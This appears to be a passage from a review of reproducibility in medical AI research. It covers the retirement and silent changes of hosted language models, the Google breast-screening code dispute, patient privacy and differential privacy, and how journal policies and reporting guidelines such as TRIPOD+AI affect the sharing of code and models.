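Commercial models with closed weights made up 77.7% of the mentions (6,936), and open-weight models, which anyone can download, made up 12.2% (1,089). The remaining 10.1% were products such as Microsoft Copilot, whose vendors publish no version or retirement date. OpenAI's models accounted for 65.7% of the mentions, so one company's decisions affect most of this literature.

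For 41.6% of the mentions (3,715), the vendor had retired the model before the paper was published or was due to retire it within the next two years. In 2.9% (256), the model was already retired at publication. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, available from June 2024 to October 2025, was retired before 57 of the 172 papers that mentioned it were published. Where a retirement date was known, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

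The two-year limit understates the problem. GPT-4 is included in the 41.6% for only 62% of the papers that used it, because the others came out more than two years before its retirement date. Readers of those papers can't use GPT-4 any more either.

The largest retirements have happened since Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their dates in July 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the end date for versions of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 27 October, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and o1. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed these three models or GPT-3.5 Turbo among its upcoming shutdowns.

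| Model | Papers found by Wolfrath and colleagues | Shutdown date | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 23 October 2026 | Shut down |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 23 October 2026 | Shut down |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 102 | 23 October 2026 | Shut down |
| o1 | 96 | 23 October 2026 | Shut down |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 11 December 2026 | Due within a week |
| GPT-4o | 1,302 | 14 January 2027 | Due |
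| GPT-4o mini | 124 | 14 January 2027 | Due |

The four models retired on 23 October account for 3,920 mentions, or 44% of the total. Another 898 mentions (10%) were of models that vendors had already retired by July. Together, retired models now account for 54% of mentions. This figure excludes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears in 83 papers and which Google had planned to retire on 20 October.

The 41.6% is also out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues counted none of the 1,426 mentions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as at risk, because neither model had a retirement date in July. With the January retirement date, every GPT-4o paper published since mid-January 2025 falls within the two years. If all 1,426 mentions did, the share would be 58%. The true figure is probably closer to 58% than to 42%, because GPT-4o only came out in May 2024 and 72% of all the mentions date from 2025 or later.

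OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o on 14 October 2026 with three months' notice. On the same page as the announcement, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum about the short notice. Even six months is often less than a medical journal takes to review and publish a paper. A team that learns of a retirement on the day it submits a paper may be unable to run the extra tests that reviewers ask for.

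When a model becomes unavailable also depends on how researchers accessed it. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from its consumer product, ChatGPT, on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, the interface through which other programs send requests. The model therefore became unavailable eleven months earlier for studies that used ChatGPT than for those that used the API. Some customers may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few people who want to check a paper could justify the cost.

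Versions of a model that customers have trained further on their own data stop working on the same day as the original. A hospital that adapted GPT-4o to its own reports will lose the adapted model in January. It will also be unable to adapt a replacement through the same service after 6 January, when OpenAI stops accepting new training jobs from its remaining customers.

### Changes under the same name

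A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's name "chat-latest", for example, is meant to refer to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI pointed the name to a new version in June, August and October 2026, so two researchers who used it in July and November would have tested different models. ChatGPT users cannot avoid such changes. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company altered the tone and phrasing of GPT-5.3 Instant without renaming it.

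Even a specific model name does not guarantee that a hosted model will give the same results over time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. On 25 September it fixed a fault in how both models received images, which had made them worse at understanding pictures, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. A radiology team that tested GPT-6 Sol on X-rays on 23 September would probably have got lower scores than a team that ran the same test a week later, although both would have reported the same model name.

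OpenAI announced that change, so careful readers can account for it. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that vendors may also update weights, redirect requests or alter a model's hidden instructions without telling anyone. Outsiders can't see such changes directly, and nobody knows how common they are. The retirement figures leave them out because they treat every model as unchanged until it is retired.

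Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the exact version string, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 instead of "GPT-4o", much as clinical studies have to give a drug's lot number. This rule is sensible because readers can use the string to identify which version produced a result and look up when the vendor will retire it. But the vendor holds the model, so once it stops running that version, readers can't use it even if they know the exact string.

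Their own study used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to read the abstracts. They reported the version, but it is one of those OpenAI will shut down on 14 January. It may last a little longer on Microsoft's Azure service, which they used and which sets its own shutdown dates. Their code is available only on request.

Switching to the vendor's suggested replacement does not reproduce the original result. Batista notes that answers, costs and settings can all change. For example, GPT-6 Astra no longer lets users set the temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers. Many studies, including the one by Wolfrath and colleagues, set it to zero to make answers as repeatable as possible, which users cannot do with GPT-6 Astra.

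### How far open weights solve the problem

Researchers can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The vendor can publish a newer version but can't withdraw or alter copies that people already have. Among language models, only open-weight ones let an outsider run the same model years later. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend them for work that has to stay reproducible, such as studies behind clinical guidelines, and want authors to archive the weights with the paper.

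Vrettos and colleagues built the OpenRad catalogue by extracting the details of each radiology model with gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model that they ran locally. They repeated the extraction for 225 papers and compared the results letter by letter. The typical match was 100% for titles and repository links, but 74% for descriptions of a model's architecture and 41% for descriptions of its limitations. Human reviewers found that the differing texts mostly meant the same thing. The same weights can therefore produce different wording, and reproducing the output exactly also requires the prompt, the settings and a way to fix the randomness.

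Open weights can also stop working for the other reasons in this section. The owner of a download page can delete it, and the program that runs the weights depends on other software. *On the Encapsulation of Medical Imaging AI Algorithms* (Meine, Mou and colleagues, 2025) notes that many models on Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing them, come without any description, and that some are incomplete or unusable as they stand. Large models also need expensive graphics cards, which many hospitals don't have.

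Performance used to be the main argument for hosted models. Wolfrath and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which open-weight models performed competitively with commercial ones at summarising medical evidence, making clinical decisions and extracting findings from radiology reports. Vendors have since replaced the models in those comparisons, so the results are weak evidence of the gap today. But they suggest that for routine jobs such as sorting reports, researchers often lose little performance by choosing an open-weight model, which they can keep.

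Researchers can't substitute an open-weight model when the study is about a hosted product. Commercial chatbots that doctors use need to be tested, but the tested version may be gone by the time the results are published. Researchers can at least save every question and answer so that others can check the scoring. Archived outputs are all that people outside OpenAI still have of one old version of GPT-3.5, and a user on the company's forum was recently looking for them.

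## Why authors withhold code and weights

Some published models are unavailable because their developers chose never to release them. The best-documented dispute over this choice concerns a breast cancer screening model from Google.

### The dispute over Google's breast screening model

In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in *Nature*. They reported that their system beat radiologists at reading mammograms in some settings and also worked in populations outside its training data. They released neither the training code nor the trained model. They wrote that the code had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware", but that the supplement described the work in enough detail for others to repeat it with public libraries.

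Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues disputed this in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020). The system has three networks, called the lesion, breast and case models. Haibe-Kains and colleagues looked for six training settings for each, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Two of the 18 entries in their table did not apply. Of the other 16, McKinney and colleagues had given seven, left one unclear and omitted eight. In The Batch's *pushing for reproducible research*, Haibe-Kains compared this to a cake recipe that lists the ingredients without the amounts.

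McKinney and colleagues had also left out the settings for data augmentation. VentureBeat, reporting on the dispute, noted that augmentation might have put several copies of the same patient into the data and biased the results. Outsiders could not rule this out without the code.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested that Google could still publish the code, even if nobody outside the company could run it, along with a small artificial example showing how the program processes new data. They also suggested publishing the model's predictions next to the correct answers, so that others could recalculate the statistics. If the data had to stay private, they suggested, a few independent experts could get access to check the analysis.

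McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue. They acknowledged omitting some settings and supplied them in an addendum, with more detail on augmentation. They also pointed out that any researcher can apply to use their largest data source, a British mammogram collection called OPTIMAM. The American mammograms belonged to a hospital system, so Google could not share them.

McKinney and colleagues did not release the remaining code. They wrote that most of the work built on components Google had already made public, and that much of the rest moved data in and out and coordinated training on Google's computers, which they considered of little use to others. Code that reads and prepares data is more useful than they suggested, because it often contains the choices that people get wrong when they rebuild a study. But even with all the code, outsiders who trained on OPTIMAM alone would have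 ended up with a different network, so they needed the weights to test the published model. McKinney and colleagues declined to release those too, citing patient privacy, medical device rules, unresolved liability and the need for medical technology to be commercially viable.

The system has since been tested much more, but mostly under conditions Google set. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports on version 1.2, which Google and its partners tested on past mammograms from five British screening services and then at 12 working screening sites. Xi and Golden's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026) explains that at those sites the system ran on Google's cloud and received 9,266 cases with the patients' identities replaced by codes. A companion paper, *Impact of using artificial intelligence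 as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), describes the networks and reports that the training data came from 76,142 women. Version 1.2 has a modified architecture, so these results cannot confirm the figures from 2020.

### Patient privacy

Privacy is a much stronger reason for withholding data than for withholding code. Wu and colleagues write that sharing code generally poses no privacy risk. The main exceptions are accidents, such as a notebook saved with patient records in its output. McDermott and colleagues found many papers with public data but no code, which privacy also can't explain.

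The privacy risk of releasing weights is harder to judge than that of releasing code, because training adjusts weights to fit individual patients' data. A network often gives more confident scores for its training images than for new ones. Someone who has a woman's mammogram could therefore run it through the model and guess whether she was in the training set. If every patient in that set had cancer, correctly guessing that she was in it would reveal her diagnosis.

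A more ambitious attacker would try to reconstruct the training images. Outside medicine, researchers have extracted near-copies of training examples from language models and image generators. A screening model returns a few scores rather than text or images, so it probably gives an attacker less information.

Neither side of the Google dispute offered much evidence on how serious the risk is for medical images. McKinney and colleagues wrote of increasing evidence that weights can expose properties of the training data. For this claim they cited only *Deep learning with differential privacy* (2016), which presents a defence, not an attack on a medical model. Haibe-Kains and colleagues cited no attack either. In 2025, Lee and colleagues still described the risk of attackers re-identifying patients from a trained model as theoretical.

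Haibe-Kains and colleagues answered the privacy concern by pointing to differential privacy, which limits how much any one patient can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one patient. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Here δ is a tiny number, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker tries to identify the training patients and wrongly flags 1% of the people who were not among them. If δ is negligible, the attacker can correctly identify at most e^ε × 1% of the training patients, which is 2.7% for ε = 1 and 20% for ε = 3. For ε = 5 the formula gives more than 100%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection against this attacker.

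Differential privacy is a good option for developers who plan from the start to release a model. The usual method limits how far each training example can move the weights and then adds random noise. Developers have to do this during training, so it could not have protected the network that McKinney and colleagues had already built. They would have had to train a new one, probably with some loss of accuracy, and outsiders would then have tested that network instead of the published one.

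### Commercial value and medical device rules

Google's mammography work has commercial value. The company has an agreement with iCAD, which sells breast imaging software, to build Google's AI into iCAD's products worldwide. All seven people who signed the 2020 reply worked for Google and owned stock in it. They compared their system with drugs and hardware devices, whose developers also need to earn money. The comparison only partly supports their case, because a drug's patent discloses its formula and independent researchers can obtain the drug and test it.

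Hicsonmez and colleagues present commercial secrecy as a dilemma. Either a paper gives enough detail for competitors to rebuild the method, in which case secrecy gains the company only a little time, or the paper has little scientific value. This argument is stronger for general methods than for trained medical models. A competitor with complete instructions would still lack the patient data, so the weights can stay valuable long after the method is public.

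Academics can have proprietary code to protect, because they also start and advise companies. Several of Google's academic critics declared shares in, or fees from, AI or biotechnology companies. Wu and colleagues argue, however, that academics have no such code and that journals could easily require them to share what they write. In the papers that Wu and colleagues surveyed, authors from industry shared code only slightly less often than others. The comparison is rough because the team classed any email address ending in .com or .org as industry, including Gmail accounts and those of many hospitals.

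McKinney and colleagues also argued that regulators often class software like theirs as a medical device, and that releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse. The later British trial partly supports this worry. When the type of mammography machine changed, the share of women the system flagged for further tests doubled, and the trial team had to adjust the system's threshold. A hospital that downloaded the weights and kept the original threshold might have called back far more women than it intended.

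The danger of misuse in clinics is a reason to restrict clinical use, but outsiders can test a model on old scans without affecting any patient. US and EU law both define a medical device largely by its intended purpose, so weights released only for research are in a different legal position from a product sold for diagnosis, though the boundary is not always clear. Other groups have released comparable models, including Mirai, an academic model that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. Its MIT licence allows almost any use.

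### Lack of time and fear of exposing errors

Hicsonmez and colleagues give three common reasons for missing code: nobody had time to tidy it, the developer left, or the company wanted to keep it secret. The list comes from their own experience, not a survey, so it does not show how common each reason is. Haibe-Kains told VentureBeat that researchers have more incentive to publish their findings than to spend time and money making sure others can replicate them.

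Hicsonmez and colleagues reject lack of time as an excuse for withholding code, arguing that messy software probably means messy results. This seems harsh, since code can be correct but hard to read, and the person who wrote it may have changed jobs before the paper came out. A better answer is that authors can share the code as it is, because untidy code is still useful. Lack of time is also a weak explanation for missing weights when authors have shared their inference code, since they only need to upload one more file.

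Few authors would admit to withholding code because others might find mistakes in it, so direct evidence of this motive is scarce. Many would have reason to worry about mistakes, since Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a survey of about 1,600 researchers from various sciences in which more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own experiments. Some serious mistakes are visible only in the code, such as training on the test data. Wu and colleagues cite models for premature birth and COVID-19 that looked more accurate than they were because of data leakage, in which a model gets information during training that it should not have.

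Authors seldom have to retract a paper when their mistakes are discovered. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a retraction rate of 0.05% for AI papers, though the rate may be so low partly because few readers can check the work. Haibe-Kains and colleagues add that making a study reproducible can help authors find problems before publication, when they can still fix them without a public correction.

### What partial release lets others test

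Developers who do not want to release everything have several options.

| What developers offer | What an outsider can test | How access can end |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and correct answers | Whether the reported statistics are right | The link dies |
| Weights and inference code | Accuracy on the outsider's own patients | The link dies or the dependencies no longer install |
| Weights on request | The same, within the terms of an agreement | The developers leave, stop replying or change the terms |
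| Weights for approved users | The same, if the weights are for the finished model | The site closes or the owner withdraws the files |
| Web demonstration | The output for a few scans | The owner closes the page or replaces the model |

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe releasing weights with inference code as the usual compromise for companies. This gives a hospital most of what it needs to test the model on its own patients, but outsiders can hardly tell what data the developers trained it on. If they test the model on a public dataset, its training data may have included the same images, so a high score may be poor evidence of how well it works on new ones.

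Access on request depends on terms that readers may not know in advance. Lee and colleagues learned of the sharing agreement for Nowak and colleagues' 2022 body composition model only after they had asked for the networks. The agreement required compliance with EU regulations. Some teams may be able to accept such terms and test the model properly, but another team's hospital may refuse to sign. Many requests never reach the stage of discussing terms, as the studies that Hamilton and colleagues reviewed showed for code.

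An agreement can also restrict what testers publish. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that predict future breast cancer from mammograms in which radiologists had found no cancer. One was Mirai, and the other three came from companies. Google's model was built with the data and one of the networks from the 2020 study. The team ran all four models on 112,621 mammograms, using its own computers, which the companies could not access. Of the women screened, 1,225 later developed cancer. Outsiders can hardly run a better retrospective test of a finished model's accuracy.

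The researchers' agreement with the companies required them to hide which model was which, so the models are labeled DL-1 to DL-4. The AUC ranged from 0.65 for DL-3 to 0.72 for DL-1. The 4% of women with the highest DL-1 scores included 19.7% of the later cancers, compared with 10.4% for DL-3. DL-3 also did clearly worse on mammograms from Philips machines than on those from GE machines, but a hospital with Philips machines cannot tell from the paper which product DL-3 is.

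PhysioNet, a website for sharing medical data and models, offers a more standard arrangement called credentialed access. Users get the site's approval, complete a training course on research with human data and sign an agreement. The terms are the same for everyone, so users don't have to negotiate with the developers.

Google used this arrangement in 2023. In *Medical AI Research Foundations*, Azizi, Freyberg and colleagues (2023) released networks for chest X-rays and pathology slides from a project called REMEDIS. Alan Karthikesalingam, one of these colleagues, had also signed the 2020 reply. The REMEDIS team trained its models first on ordinary photographs, then on unlabelled medical images and finally on labelled ones. Azizi and colleagues released only networks from the second step whose medical training images were already public.

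These networks turn an image into a list of numbers but make no diagnosis. Outsiders can test whether they are a good starting point for a new model, but cannot check the accuracy of the finished diagnostic models. Releasing the networks without the diagnostic models greatly reduces the privacy problem and probably avoids most of the device rules. The instructions list a training resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, but the sample code takes chest X-rays of 448 by 448. They also require a TensorFlow version above 2.11 with no upper limit, so a later release could stop the networks from loading.

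Lee and colleagues suggest web demonstrations for commercial models, such as a page for trying out a system that measures how much of a patient's lungs COVID-19 has affected. A demonstration can show that a program exists and gives plausible results. To estimate its accuracy, however, a tester would need to run perhaps hundreds of scans with known answers, and privacy rules would stop many hospitals from uploading those to a company's website. The company could also see the test cases, which Rothwell and colleagues were careful to prevent.

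### Do papers with open code get more citations?

Citations could give authors a selfish reason to share. Wu and colleagues found that papers with both public data and shared code averaged 110% more citations than papers with neither. Among the machine learning conference papers that Hicsonmez and colleagues examined, those with public code averaged more than twice as many citations as those without. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that this is a correlation.

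One likely explanation for the higher citation counts of open papers is where they appeared. About 60% to 70% of the papers from the three health AI conferences used public data, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers, and the conference papers also shared code more often. If conference papers are cited more for other reasons, sharing will seem to increase citations. Suppose 500 conference papers have 30 citations each and 2,000 journal papers have 10 each, whether or not they are open. If half of the conference papers and a tenth of the journal papers are open, the open papers average 21.1 citations and the others 12.4, a 70% difference even though sharing has no effect in this invented example.

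The way Wu and colleagues counted citations may add to the gap, because they used broader sources for conference papers, the group that shared more often. For PubMed papers, they used a tool that draws on PubMed's own citation records. For conference papers, they used Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar, which also count citations from many preprints and conference papers.

The team's search for public data mainly found well-known datasets. Papers that use the same dataset compare results and cite one another, which raises their citation counts whether or not they share code. Well-funded groups may also find it easier to prepare code and to produce widely cited work.

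Even if releasing code caused the whole difference in citations, a typical author might not notice it. Most of the papers had fewer than ten citations, so a few highly cited ones can raise an average considerably. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the citation counts of papers with and without code overlap so much that individual academics may see no meaningful difference.

Sharing code probably brings some citations, since people who use a group's code usually cite its paper. To find out how many, researchers could compare papers with and without code from the same venue and year on similar topics, or check whether a paper's citations rose after its authors added code. A journal could get a clearer answer by offering a random half of its authors help with releasing code and comparing the two groups' citations a few years later.

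## Whether journal rules and reporting guidelines change what is released

Of the five radiology journals that Lee and colleagues audited, only *Radiology* required authors to disclose their code, and none required them to release a model. *Radiology* published 21 of the deep learning papers, of which 14 (67%) shared some code and 2 (10%) shared a model that others could use.

The audit doesn't give separate code rates for the other four journals, but a rough estimate is possible. Across all five journals, authors shared training code for 25 of the 113 deep learning papers. If the 14 *Radiology* papers were all among the 25, the other journals had 11 of 92 (12%). Those journals also published 11 of the 13 usable models, again equal to 12% of their 92 papers. Papers in the journal with a code rule therefore probably shared code much more often than papers in the others, but they were no more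 likely to provide a usable model.

Most authors supplied what the journal asked for and no more, though a third of the *Radiology* papers shared no code despite the rule. Lee and colleagues write that the rule "led to" the sharing, but data from one journal in one year cannot establish that. The rate of model sharing is also uncertain, since 2 of 21 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 3% to 29%.

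### Papers that cite TRIPOD+AI

Journals often ask authors to submit a completed reporting checklist. The original TRIPOD checklist has no item on code, although a companion document discussed code sharing. TRIPOD+AI added an item on code. Among papers from 2025, Sounack and colleagues found that 30 of the 101 that cited only TRIPOD+AI shared code (29.7%), compared with 42 of the 356 that cited only TRIPOD (11.8%). The difference is 18 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 27), so chance is unlikely to explain it.

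But authors choose which guideline to cite. Early adopters of a guideline with "AI" in its name probably include more programmers, who are used to posting code. Some may have cited it because their journal told them to, and that journal may also have a code policy. Sounack and colleagues acknowledge that differences in study type and journal may explain part of the gap.

The yearly totals are weak evidence on whether TRIPOD+AI changed what authors did or only attracted those who would have shared code anyway. The 101 papers would have raised the overall rate for 2025 by nearly 4 points (101/468 × 18) if the guideline's code item caused the whole gap, and not at all if the guideline only attracted authors who already shared. The small rise from 2024 to 2025 is too uncertain to rule out either explanation. Some 2024 papers had also already cited TRIPOD+AI, which makes the two harder to tell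 apart.

A guideline can also only influence researchers who use it. *Open science practices need substantial improvement* (Collins, Whittle and colleagues, 2024) examined studies that used machine learning to predict outcomes for cancer patients. Only 8 studies (18%) mentioned any reporting guideline, and 4 of those used TRIPOD. Twelve studies (26%) had a statement about sharing code, and two of those studies offered the code on request. Eleven (24%) gave enough information for others to use the model.

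### Journals with rates from 0% to 71%

Sounack and colleagues compared the 71 journals that had more than ten articles in their sample. *Nature Communications* had the highest rate of code sharing, with 10 of 14 articles (71.4%). *npj Digital Medicine* followed with 16 of 28 (57.1%), and *PLOS Digital Health* and *PLOS Medicine* each had 10 of 19 (52.6%). In 17 journals, no article shared code.

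A journal with 11 articles and a true code-sharing rate of 12% would show no shared code about a quarter of the time, so several of the 17 journals may have had none by chance. The highest rates, though, are too high to be due to chance.

All four of the top journals give authors guidance on sharing code, but two of them also specialise in digital medicine, and many of their authors write software for a living. Clinical journals receive more papers from doctors who fitted one regression with a statistics package and may never have used GitHub. Strict rules can also put off authors who don't want to share. Lee and colleagues suspect that some developers, especially those with commercial interests, would post a preprint instead of submitting to a journal that required them to release the model. That would raise the journal's sharing rate without anyone releasing more code.

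Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research*, compared journals within a single field, which removes some of these differences. They examined 453 papers published from 2016 to 2021 in eight leading journals that cover computational biology. Five journals required code sharing and three encouraged it. They report that articles under a mandatory policy were 2.3 times more likely to share code, but 2.3 is an odds ratio. Since about half of all the papers shared code, it corresponds to sharing rates of roughly 58% under mandatory policies and 37% under the others, so the mandatory rate was about one and a half times as high.

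The code-sharing rate was 88% in *Bioinformatics*, which required code, and 19% in *Nucleic Acids Research*, which encouraged it. The type of paper may matter as much as the rule, because *Bioinformatics* mostly publishes computational methods, while *Nucleic Acids Research* also publishes a lot of laboratory work. A mandatory policy probably increases code sharing, but nobody has measured that increase separately from the effect of the kinds of authors and papers a journal attracts.

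Journals with higher sharing rates did not reliably have better repositories. When Sounack and colleagues scored repositories on features such as documentation, licences and tests, no journal consistently came first or last. *PLOS Digital Health* had the best average, 11.9% above the mean, while the lowest-ranked journal scored zero on seven features. Several team members have declared roles at the journals they compared, and one is editor-in-chief of *PLOS Digital Health*. Measuring sharing rates requires little judgement, but the repository scores depend partly on the language model's less reliable answers about documentation.

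*npj Digital Medicine* gives example code availability statements in its instructions for authors, but Sounack and colleagues did not see those examples repeated in the journal's papers.

### What the rules ask authors to provide

Some rules require authors to release something, while others only require them to say whether they have. Under item 18f of TRIPOD+AI, authors should "provide details of the availability of the analytical code", meaning the code for cleaning data and for building and evaluating the model. They can comply by writing that the code is unavailable.

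A different item, number 22, covers trained models. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026) quote it in full in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*. Under this item, authors should give enough detail to make predictions for new patients, for example through a formula, code, an object (such as a saved model file) or an application programming interface. They should also state any restrictions on access, including whether the model is proprietary. A file of weights would satisfy this item, but so would an interface to a hosted model that a company can later withdraw.

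CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, is the equivalent guideline for imaging papers. Item 43 of its 2024 version asks for a statement on the availability of "software, trained model, and/or data". The "and/or" allows a statement to cover the data and omit the weights. Lee and colleagues point out that CLAIM does not explicitly address regression models, so it has no item that asks for their coefficients. They propose separate entries for code, weights and regression formulas, and want authors who withhold a model to give the reason.

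| Rule | Code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | State whether it is available (item 18f) | Describe the full model and any restrictions on access (item 22) |
| CLAIM 2024 | State whether it is available (item 43) | Named in the same item, joined by "and/or" |
| *Radiology* | Required | Not required |
| *npj Digital Medicine* (Nature Portfolio) | Code availability section required; editors may decline a paper over missing code | Not named in the rule on declining papers |
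| *PLOS Medicine* | Required for papers submitted since 22 April 2026 | Not mentioned |

The editors of *npj Digital Medicine* "reserve the right to decline the manuscript if important code is unavailable". They evidently do not reject every paper that lacks shared code, since 12 of the journal's 28 papers in the sample had none.

*PLOS Medicine* has the most detailed of these policies. The journal used to expect authors to share their code. Under PLOS's *Code Sharing Guidance*, authors must now release all the code they wrote that directly relates to their findings, and it must be public when the paper appears. If a repository issues a permanent identifier only on publication, the journal holds the paper until the authors supply it. Authors who cannot share their data must still share their code, and the journal suggests adding synthetic data that works with the code.

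The policy allows exemptions for legal, ethical and contractual reasons, and the journal's staff or editors assess them. Under one of its model statements for such cases, the statistical code is available on request if a committee approves. Authors may also use an "all rights reserved" licence, which lets others read the code but not reuse it freely. The guidance recommends a README and a description of the software environment, with containers as an optional further step.

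For machine learning, PLOS's guidance refers authors to outside guidelines. A group that uploads its training code but keeps its weights private therefore seems to comply, as most groups did at *Radiology*. Elsewhere, PLOS tells authors that their software should "remain usable over time regardless of versions or upgrades", which is hard to achieve without pinned dependencies.

The new rule allows a better test of journal policy. Researchers could compare papers submitted to *PLOS Medicine* in the year before April 2026 with those submitted in the year after, and do the same at a similar journal that did not change its policy. The earlier rate of 10 in 19 is a rough baseline. Papers under the new rule can only recently have begun to appear, so it is too early to make the comparison.

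### Statements with nothing behind them

Few journals in medicine as a whole require authors to share data or code. *Questionable practices in data and code sharing policy in high-profile medical journal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of 931 medical journals in the top quarter by impact factor, treating data and code together. An availability statement was required by 393 journals (42.2%), but only 120 (12.9%) required authors to share anything, and 85 (9.1%) required both.

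Journals with higher impact factors were somewhat more likely to require a statement (correlation 0.20) but no more likely to require sharing (0.01). Of the 85 journals that required both, 60 described no measures to ensure that the shared material was genuine and valid, and 52 did not make invalid sharing a reason to refuse publication.

Li and colleagues then examined 3,191 papers from *The BMJ*, *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*. All four journals required a statement, and the sample runs from the year each one introduced its policy to the end of 2022.

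| What the paper said about its data or code | Papers | Share of all 3,191 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,075 | 33.7% |
| Available on request | 940 | 29.5% |
| Not shared | 745 | 23.3% |
| Publicly available | 431 | 13.5% |

A third of the papers broke the rule by including no statement. Nearly a quarter complied with a statement declining to share, and 435 of those 745 papers gave no reason. Editors would therefore need to enforce Lee and colleagues' proposal that authors must explain why they withhold a model.

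Li and colleagues could not access the material for 168 (39%) of the 431 papers that described it as public. The material was accessible for the other 263 papers, or 8% of the whole sample. Some of the 168 links may have worked at publication and failed later, so the 39% doesn't measure how many authors made false claims.

The abstract highlights a much lower figure, with only 16 papers (0.5%) fully living up to their statements. That percentage includes the 2,760 papers that never offered public material. Among the 431 that did, the rate was 3.7%. The test was strict, since a paper failed if the answer to any question was "no" or "probably no". Few of these papers are about AI, and clinical trials have stronger privacy reasons to withhold data than prediction studies have to withhold code. But editors may well check links about as rarely in prediction studies, since they handle both kinds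 of paper in much the same way.

### TRIPOD-Code

Neither TRIPOD+AI nor CLAIM specifies what a good repository contains. TRIPOD-Code, an extension of TRIPOD still in development, is meant to do so. Its executive committee includes Gary Collins and Karel Moons, who led the earlier TRIPOD guidelines.

Pollard and colleagues set out five stages. The first is Sounack and colleagues' review of current practice. The second is a Delphi survey, in which experts vote anonymously, see how the group voted and then vote again. The committee plans to invite at least 200 people, including researchers, editors, funders, regulators and patients. Participants will rate each proposed item from 1 to 5 in up to three rounds. An item goes forward if at least 70% of participants rate it 4 or 5.

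About 15 of the participants will then join the committee at an online meeting and vote again, with the same 70% threshold. Items that get 60% to 69% will be reconsidered. The committee will test a draft with authors, students, reviewers and editors, then write the final checklist and publicise it.

The list will probably include software dependencies, licence terms, long-term archiving, and whether the code is modular, tested and reproducible. The review measured most of these, so the committee will be able to use its results as a baseline for later papers. Gundersen and colleagues had little evidence for their claim that the quality of documentation hardly matters once code is public, so the claim is a weak reason to shorten the list.

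For a hospital that wants to run a finished model, the main limitation is scope. Pollard and colleagues plan to cover mainly the code behind published results and treat model sharing separately, partly because authors often have to store trained weights apart from the code. They promise some guidance on models and may refer readers to other standards. They also ask the panel to favour items relevant to nearly all prediction studies. This will probably make the panel less likely to include any item on weights, because many of these studies use regressions, which have no weight files.

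The first stage is complete, but the checklist itself does not seem to be out yet.

### Ticking boxes without checking

One objection to all these checklists is that authors can tick an item without doing what it says, and that editors and reviewers seldom check. The results from the four leading general journals support this objection, and the policies often acknowledge it. PLOS encourages but does not require reviewers to look at the code, and makes authors responsible for its quality. The original TRIPOD statement, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (2015), warns readers not to use the checklist to assess the quality of a study.

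Defenders can reply that a completed checklist gives others a specific claim that is easy to check, such as "Code available at this address, with dependencies listed in this file." In Sharma and colleagues' sample, 179 of the 209 papers with a code availability statement shared code (86%), compared with 47 of the 244 without one (19%). Much of that difference must arise because authors who have posted code have something to put in a statement. If a journal made everyone write one, many authors would write that their code is unavailable, as happened at the four general journals.

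A checklist can do what the reply describes, but only if somebody does the checking. An editorial assistant can open a link in a minute, and doing so before publication would catch private repositories, mistyped addresses and empty folders. Most journals with mandatory policies don't describe this step.

Software could do some of the checking. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find 13 open science practices in 303 articles from ten general medical journals. The models reliably found practices that authors report in standard statements, such as funding, conflicts of interest and data sharing. They did badly on code sharing, which is rarer and which authors describe less consistently, and a larger model did not solve the problem.

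The team used Llama models from 2024 and gave them only short extracts of each article. Sounack and colleagues got much better results with a newer model that was given the full text, so the difficulty is partly technical. A fixed place and wording for code statements would still make the job easier for software and human readers. Conflict-of-interest statements already work this way because journals require them in every paper.

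## Technical checks for links, weights and working models

The eight steps below test whether a published model still works. The checks that take the least effort come first, so that if one fails, the later ones can be skipped.

| Step | Failures it catches or prevents | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open the link and record the exact code version | Dead, private and mistyped links | Empty repositories; code that differs from the code behind the results |
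| List the files and find the weights | Empty repositories and missing weights | Weights from the wrong model or training run |
| Record a checksum of the weights | Later damage or replacement | A file that was wrong from the start |
| Build in a clean environment | Missing or conflicting dependencies | Missing files that the program opens only when it runs |
| Run a sample case | Crashes and missing files | Plausible but wrong output |
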